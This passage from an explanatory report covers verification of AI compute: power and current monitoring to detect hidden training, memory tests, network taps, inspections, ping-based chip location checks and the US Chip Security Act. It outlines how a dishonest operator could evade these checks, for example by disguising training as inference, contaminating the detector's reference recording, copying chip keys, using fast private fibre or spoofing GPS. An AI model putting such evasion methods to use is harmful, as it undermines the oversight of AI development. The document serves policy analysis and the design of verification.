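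Chips also spend time idle or waiting, and the auditor has to establish that the operator couldn't have used this time for other work. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, in which the task is to estimate, from a workload and a description of the cluster, how efficiently the cluster could run the workload and how much power it should use.

One direct way to account for AI chips could be to read their usage counters. The H100 already counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that software with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress these counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log to preserve the readings.

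Even accurate counters may reveal too much. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which used performance counters to extract secrets from confidential virtual machines. The attacks worked because some operations run differently depending on the data. Publishing only hourly totals, calculated inside the protected area, would reduce this risk but make short hidden jobs harder to find.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

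Every calculation uses energy, which a power meter outside the server can measure without relying on the operator's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation such a meter could rule out. But the energy per operation varies, which makes this difficult. On an NVIDIA A100, it ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit multiplications of unfavourable numbers.

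If the auditor can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A dishonest operator can run the declared work cheaply, let the auditor assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. As a fraction of the machine's capacity, its upper limit is

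β = the smaller of h × (r₂ − r₁) / r₃ + b and (1 − h) × g

The share of capacity in declared use is h, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, and r₃ is the energy per hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power, and g is the speed of the hidden number format relative to the declared one. For hidden 8-bit work on an A100, r₃ is 0.51 picojoules, b is about 0.26 and g is 2. The limit is highest when h is 0.42, where both expressions give about 1.16.

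In the worst case, then, the number of hidden operations the meter can't rule out exceeds the number the machine could have done in the declared format during the whole period. This is a mathematical upper bound, and there may be no single schedule that reaches it. Kimpson and colleagues also built a cheating schedule that hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

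The ceiling, β, falls when the auditor has more information. It drops to 0.34 if the auditor reruns the declared work to measure its energy use and also knows the chip's clock speed. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1, and no deployable method can currently provide the clock speed independently. Assuming that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as two measured parts of a language model reduces β to 0.071. Excluding the idle power of a cold chip reduces it further, to 0.059.

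Even the last figure is almost six times Gloria Z's 1%. If it applied to all 10,000 GPUs in the example, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues tested one type of GPU, relied on its internal energy counter, and give no limit for a whole facility. The estimate also counts 8-bit operations, which they don't consider suitable for training a frontier model. For hidden 16-bit work, the ceilings are 0.66 with the meter alone and 0.23 with reruns at a known clock speed.

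Power meters are more useful for finding extra hardware. The reading at the building's main supply should equal the sum of the readings from everything it feeds, apart from losses. Parshall tested this kind of energy balance with data from the Caltech campus and found background noise of 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts. An H100 draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server's other components, so 100 undeclared H100s on an unmetered circuit would draw about 100 kilowatts. Noise would probably be higher in a large data centre. The method wouldn't detect a second job on a declared GPU, because the GPU's metered power would already include it.

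### Recognising the kind of work

Rapid changes in a chip's current reveal more about its workload than its total energy use does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Training is recognisable largely because power dips briefly with each update to the model's weights.

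The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of these, the classifier still detected at least 99% of the disguised training when it had been trained only on the other disguises. The fourth disguise trained a small set of extra weights and mixed these updates with ordinary inference. The classifier detected 48 to 88% of it, depending on the model, and adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

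An auditor can't anticipate every way to disguise undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a detector only on the declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle) and had it flag anything different. On a test day, the operator's software hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting 5 to 240 seconds, between periods of inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

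Kimpson also tested the single-GPU version of the second-machine problem, in which training runs as a separate process on capacity that inference leaves spare. The detector flagged every such recording. But in the hardest case, the lowest-scoring recording was only slightly above the threshold, and a few recordings of honest inference scored higher than it did.

The method depends on a reference recording that contains no training. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recording used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of the hardest case to zero. The detector still recognised undisguised training and gave no false alarms, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recording closely enough to be sure that nobody was training during it.

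False alarms could also be a problem in a large data centre. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day. One alarm is far too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but the rate would have to be far lower before inspectors could investigate every alarm. An alarm also shows only that the work differs from the reference, not that it is training.

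One meter for the whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre where thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second. A meter that took two readings a second could detect this rhythm in at least 96% of cases, with false alarms in 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 to 267% more computation.

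These results don't apply to a hidden 1%, because the training run in the simulation used 90% of the data centre's peak AI power. Four smaller training runs, each using about 1.25%, were part of the normal background that the detector was supposed to ignore. A hidden job the size of the one in Gloria Z's example would look like one of them.

### Network traffic, memory and inspections

Training across many GPUs requires them to exchange large amounts of data, and an undeclared job should produce traffic that doesn't fit the declared work. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that record a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. Trusted computers would then check whether the sample matches the declared work. The paper lists suitable taps and the software to analyse their data as still to be developed.

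Confidential computing complicates this because Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links between them. A tap on encrypted links would record only the amount and timing of the traffic, unless the auditor's analysis system also received the keys, which would let it read prompts or weights. A lack of traffic also doesn't prove that no training is taking place. In DiLoCo, a method Parshall describes, separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and exchange updates only occasionally.

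A different approach is to occupy the memory a hidden model would need. In Monfared and colleagues' test, the auditor fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, the auditor sends fresh random numbers, and the GPU has to combine them with data from many places in that memory and return a hash. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. Moving 50 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes per second, for example, would add about a second.

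Gloria Z suggests using such tests to check that the declared model is in a GPU's memory. If an 80-gigabyte GPU had to hold a 50-gigabyte model and 25 gigabytes of random data, only 5 gigabytes would remain for anything else. But an inference service also needs a varying amount of memory for the conversations it is processing. Too much random data would slow the service, and too little would leave space for hidden work.

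Another weakness for counting chips is that the test can't tell two GPUs of the same model apart. Monfared and colleagues use tiny differences in rounding to tie the answer to a model of GPU, not to an individual chip. An operator might keep one spare GPU to answer for another, if the connection between them were fast enough. Combining the test with the chip's signing key would make this harder. The team ran its experiments on NVIDIA's Turing and Hopper generations and describes the measurements as indicators rather than proof.

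Inspectors can find things that no signal shows, such as an unlisted server, a broken seal or a cable that isn't on the plans. They can also confirm that GPUs reported as broken are in storage. As with declarations, a random check of 300 GPUs would very probably find at least one undeclared GPU if 1% were undeclared. This works only if inspectors can choose from all the chips in the building, including those the operator left off the list. Inspecting a server also doesn't reveal what software it ran in the past.

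| Check | What it can detect | What it may reveal about users | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage counters | More computation than the operator declared | Secrets, if readings are detailed | Nine GPU types for recognising training; operators can forge the readings |
| Power meter for the building | Extra hardware, or a dominant training run | Probably little beyond how busy the service is | Training detection in simulations only |
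| Current probe on each GPU | Work that differs from the declarations | Details of the model, and possibly text | One H200 |
| Network taps | Unexplained exchanges between chips | Prompts, if the taps can read the traffic | Suitable devices still to be developed |
| Memory tests | Data or models moved out of a GPU's memory | Probably little, since the auditor needs only hashes and timings | Experiments on two GPU generations |
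| Inspections | Unlisted chips, altered cables, broken seals | Little, if inspectors can't open files | Decades of use in nuclear arms control |

None of the technical checks has had a published trial on thousands of real GPUs. The nine-type test of counters, a study by Rahman and Tajdari that Kimpson describes, detected training 98% of the time, but only 43% of the time when the training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect.

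Gargiulo and Kulp warn about current probes, citing attacks that recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals. Other work reconstructed users' text from the pattern of which parts of a model were active. The fast probes that best detect hidden training may therefore also be the most intrusive.

### Cost, secrecy and feasibility

The most obvious objection is the price of new chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 10,000 GPUs in the example would cost $300 million. They instead propose attaching taps and sensors to existing hardware first, and building better security into later generations, which companies will buy anyway.

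Retrofitting would also require an operator that serves many models to record a reference for each kind of workload, under supervision and on several days. When Kimpson used a reference from a single session, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. The auditor would also need separate, physically secure computers to analyse the data and rerun some of the work.

Operators may worry that an auditor's sensors could steal their models or sabotage their machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs, scan the finished devices, and take a random sample apart. The devices would have no internet connection, and the operator would control how much information leaves the site. The auditor could run the secure computers inside a room while the operator guarded it and checked people on their way out. A test that returned only "pass"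 or "fail" could reveal very little about a model.

Chips that need a licence raise another concern, because whoever issues the licences could shut down a country's data centres. One remedy is to require several parties to approve any refusal. Baker and colleagues also describe another, in which the operator's own chips issue the licences and the auditor only monitors them, so the auditor would know about every licence but couldn't block it.

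It is also doubtful whether the hardware can be made secure enough. Baker and colleagues report that researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies in 2024. They expect that a determined state could break the security features of current AI chips. They therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification, including taps, sensors and evidence from staff, any of which could in principle reveal a violation if the others failed.

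The layers may not be fully independent. Taps, power meters and current probes all require the auditor to predict what honest work should look like, and a mistake in that prediction could affect all three. Gloria Z counts completeness among the problems with no settled design, but expects that several imperfect checks might be enough together. An operator would have to falsify the power readings, the memory tests and the declarations consistently and at the same time. This is plausible, but none of the 2026 trials tested such a combination, and the measured margins for power are still well above 1%.

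Evidence from staff could be available sooner. A hidden training run needs engineers to write the software and technicians to keep the machines running, and some may be willing to report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively easy to introduce because they need no new hardware. How useful these measures are depends on how many people know about the hidden work and how loyal they are, and a state could keep the risk of exposure low by threatening its engineers.

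## What would tracking the location of AI chips add?

An attestation identifies a chip and its software but not the chip's location. This matters to an auditor because seals, power meters and cameras cover only the building where inspectors installed them. If the operator of the 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example moved 500 of them to a second site, those GPUs could keep answering the auditor's challenges over the internet, and the equipment at the first site couldn't detect what else they did.

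Evidence of location would tie each report to a declared site and help the auditor notice chips that had moved or stopped responding. The auditor would still need the inventory and the accounting checks inside the site, because location doesn't show whether a GPU is running an approved model or a secret training run. Location needs to be checked less often than software, though. An operator can load a different program within minutes, but moving racks of servers to another country probably takes days, so one check a day may be enough.

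### How a reply time limits the distance

Most current proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They compared several methods and favoured measuring how long a chip takes to answer a short message, or ping.

1. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, notes the time and sends the chip a fresh random number.
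2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance, then repeats the test from other landmark servers.

The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, so if the signal went through fibre all the way, the limit is about 500 km.

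An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply or sending it by a longer route, but not nearer. The chip can't sign the random number before receiving it. Without the chip's key, a computer next to the landmark server can't sign it either, so it would have to forward the number to the distant chip and wait.

Only a quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close. A chip that answers a server in Singapore after 60 milliseconds could be in the same city or up to 9,000 km away. Even honest operators' chips often reply slowly, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS's study gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, a distance of about 7,500 km, that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also adds to the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible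 distance. In Brass and Aarne's informal experiments with real ping times, the strict speed-of-light limit seemed likely to leave many correctly located chips unconfirmed, perhaps more than half.

A verifier can reduce these failures by assuming a lower speed, based on how fast ordinary traffic travels in the region. But a dishonest operator could then use dark fibre, which is private cable without the usual congestion and detours, to make a distant chip answer as fast as the verifier expects from a nearby one. The only limit an operator cannot beat is the one based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

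Using several servers narrows the area where a chip could be. A circle with a radius of 750 km around Seoul includes parts of China, North Korea and Japan. A quick reply to another server in southern Japan would add a second circle, and the chip would have to be where the two overlap. The servers must be close to any border that matters. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul can rule it out only if the reply arrives in under 4 milliseconds. A server in the Polish city of Gdańsk can rule out the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, only if the reply arrives in under 0.67 milliseconds.

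Precision is therefore a problem for auditors. IAPS's study puts it at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and on how many landmark servers are nearby. That is often enough to show that a chip isn't in a forbidden country, which the study considers the easier problem and worth solving as soon as possible. It isn't enough to distinguish two data centres in the same city. Even if the auditor put a landmark server inside the building, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond would leave an uncertainty of 15 km, so somebody has to visit the building to confirm that the chip is there.

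This assumes that only the genuine chip has its key. Researchers have copied attestation keys, and someone who copied this one could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark server and move the GPU anywhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences instead of by a stored key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a registry would have to distinguish very large numbers of chips of the same model.

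The auditor also has to check that the same GPU answered the ping and did the declared work. Otherwise an operator could keep a few GPUs at the declared site to answer pings and send the work elsewhere. The GPU would have to sign both the location test and the workload record with the same key.

### Tests so far, and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on NVIDIA's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier wouldn't have to build a network from scratch. However, whoever controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements, so a verifier that rents servers also has to trust the company that provides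 them.

A test on cloud GPUs in June 2026 went further and put the location measurements into an attestation certificate. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes hashing each landmark's name, delay and response together so that later changes can be detected. The measured delays were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the 11 false sites tested around the world. One of the 169 landmarks that responded had the wrong position on record, so its reply appeared to arrive faster than light. The researchers discarded it because it disagreed with the others, which a verifier with only one or two landmarks couldn't have done.

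The method looks cheap compared with replacing chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is for 500 servers at $25,000 each. The 2024 study's summary gives a much lower estimate of less than $1 million in total for several years, but either amount is small for a chip company of NVIDIA's size.

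In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor how their chips perform across data centres. It could also indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald write that NVIDIA has also confirmed it is developing location checks based on delays in communication between chips and its servers. These checks will reportedly appear first on Blackwell GPUs.

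The software is opt-in, so an operator with something to hide can leave it off. NVIDIA also runs the servers that take the measurements, so an auditor would have to trust NVIDIA unless it had access to those servers or ran its own landmark servers.

### Satellites, inspections and paperwork

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing, but it was not designed to stop an owner from falsifying the location. A GPS receiver calculates its position from unencrypted radio signals, and anyone nearby can broadcast false ones. IAPS's study cites one attack that cost about $200 and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything unusual. The signals are also weak inside data centres, and the chips have no antenna.

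Labels can also mislead inspectors who check serial numbers in person. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in during an inspection for equipment that had already gone to China. An inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching a machine on and having its chip sign a random number, because a replica has no key to sign with.

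Video can replace some visits if the inspector directs the person holding the camera and asks for unexpected actions, such as holding up a code. The main risk is that software could generate convincing fake video in real time.

Inspectors could also pick chips at random and ask the owner to send them in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Pulling a few GPUs from servers would not be unusually disruptive, since technicians in one fleet of 1,056 GPUs replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. A smuggler might be able to fly a single chip back from a neighbouring country within 48 hours, but probably not a hundred.

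| Evidence | What it can establish | How an operator could falsify it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply times | The chip is within a certain distance | Copied key, unexpectedly fast private cable, compromised landmark | Works only when the chip is switched on and connected |
| Satellite positioning | Position to within 3–100 m | False radio signals | Needs extra hardware and a clear signal |
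| On-site inspection | The chip is in this building on this day | Replicas and false labels | Costly, and soon out of date |
| Directed video tour | The operator can show the requested chips | Synthetic video | Weaker than a visit |
| Return request | The owner can produce the chip at short notice | Swapped serial numbers or a replica | Needs secure storage and trained staff |
| Company statement | What the company is willing to declare | False documents | Depends on the company's honesty |

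Avellar and Grunewald rate reply times, inspections and return requests as highly effective, video as moderately effective and export documents as weak. These ratings are their own judgements, and they concern smuggling rather than a government that could extract keys. They recommend checking reply times to pings continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This combination also makes sense for an audit, because an unannounced visit can confirm which building the chips are in and pings can check that they stay there in the weeks between visits. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond to pings, so tracking them still depends on paperwork, seals or a visit.

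### Rules on where data is processed

Location evidence could also help customers check where a service processes their data. Companies and public bodies sometimes have to keep records within one country or region. A private inference service can prove that it runs the agreed software even if its load balancer sends requests to another country when local machines are busy.

According to IAPS's study, researchers developed most timing methods to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data abroad to save money, despite a contract or law against it. Such a company has much to lose if customers find out and probably wouldn't extract keys from chips to hide the move. Timing methods are therefore better suited to catching such a company than a smuggler or a state.

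To use location tracking, a provider could include signed measurements from landmark servers in its attestation, and the customer's software could refuse to send a prompt if the measurements didn't fit the agreed region. The required precision depends on the rule. Suppose a German hospital wants its data processed only in Germany. A reply to a server in Frankfurt within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 750 km, which rules out the United States but not London or Zurich. To prove that the chip is within 100 km of Frankfurt, and therefore in Germany, the reply would have to arrive within 0.67 milliseconds.

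Even then, the measurement covers only the chip that ran the model. Code reviewers would still have to check that the software sends no data abroad and that nobody in another country can log in to the machine.

### The Chip Security Act

US political interest in locating chips comes from concern about smuggling. US export rules bar the sale of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to China, but the Commerce Department has few ways to track chips after export. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025.

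Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including the Democrat Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment. In June, Huizenga offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add similar text to the annual defence bill.

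The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by the Office of Rep. Huizenga, required location verification on every covered chip before export. The later versions let Commerce choose among "chip security mechanisms". These include periodic audits at the buyer's site, statements from a US-based company that it still controls all the chips, pings from a trusted landmark server, and any other method Commerce finds convincing.

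| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Location verification | Commerce's choice | Commerce's choice |
| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion | Within 180 days | Rule within one year | Optional part of the rule |
| Study of stronger methods | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Must Commerce then require them? | Yes | No | No |

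All deadlines run from the day the act becomes law. Under the June text, Commerce would also report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it plans to use, and propose regulations within 270 days.

Negotiators have since put the act into the defence bill for 2027. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages, on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport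 till Kina* (2026), names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip laws in the bill. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and still needed final votes in both chambers. Neither Reuters nor Techkoll gives the deadlines in the negotiated text, which may differ from those in the June text.

The act would do little directly for someone auditing an AI service. The June version exempts chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI data centres are. Its test is whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, so a GPU could move from one Malaysian data centre to another and still pass. The act also doesn't cover what a chip computes or who uses it, so a Chinese company could use the internet to rent a chip in a permitted location. The defence bill addresses this gap separately by making Commerce require licences for remote access.

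Auditors could still reuse the landmark servers, the firmware and the chip registry. The June text allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty.

### Objections to the act

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that NVIDIA's representatives had been more positive in private. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, they told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, but never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

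Foster cosponsors the bill and wants it to succeed, and his is the only account. Still, it fits what NVIDIA has announced about its software and the earlier demonstration on the H100. The association's statement may also be partly right, since pinging a chip is much easier than proving that the system works across a whole export market with smugglers trying to defeat it. The later versions of the bill weaken the objection because Commerce could accept inspections or company statements instead. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

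That flexibility worries people who want stronger enforcement. Rehman points out that the act calls for "periodic" audits, not random or unannounced ones. A company that knows inspectors come every January can bring chips back or remove incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman, who has no legal training, concedes that "periodic" doesn't have to mean regular intervals, so Commerce could still write surprise visits into its rules. Rehman also complains that better protection might not arrive until about four years after the act becomes law, because the act allows two years for the study of stronger methods and up to two more for Commerce to act on it.

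The security objection is that any new function in a chip could give attackers another way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a deliberate backdoor for the US government. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in it, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The center also doubts that location checks would be reliable at scale.

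The comparison to the Clipper chip is only partly fair, because that chip was designed to let the government read private calls, while a ping needs only a signature on a random number, which current GPUs can already produce. But new firmware to answer pings would become part of the trusted computing base, and a mistake in it could expose more than the chip's location.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters, replies that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This somewhat overstates the June text, which says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), hardware changes or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's security. The text does not prohibit manufacturers from adding them.

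Privacy depends mainly on who keeps the results. A ping reveals a rough location but no prompts, and a data centre's address is often public. A government database with the location and user of every exported chip would be more sensitive, because it would show which companies and foreign governments were building up computing power, and where. Some countries also restrict the transfer of such data abroad. The June text requires Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in those countries and to allow flexibility, but it does not specify who would hold the records.
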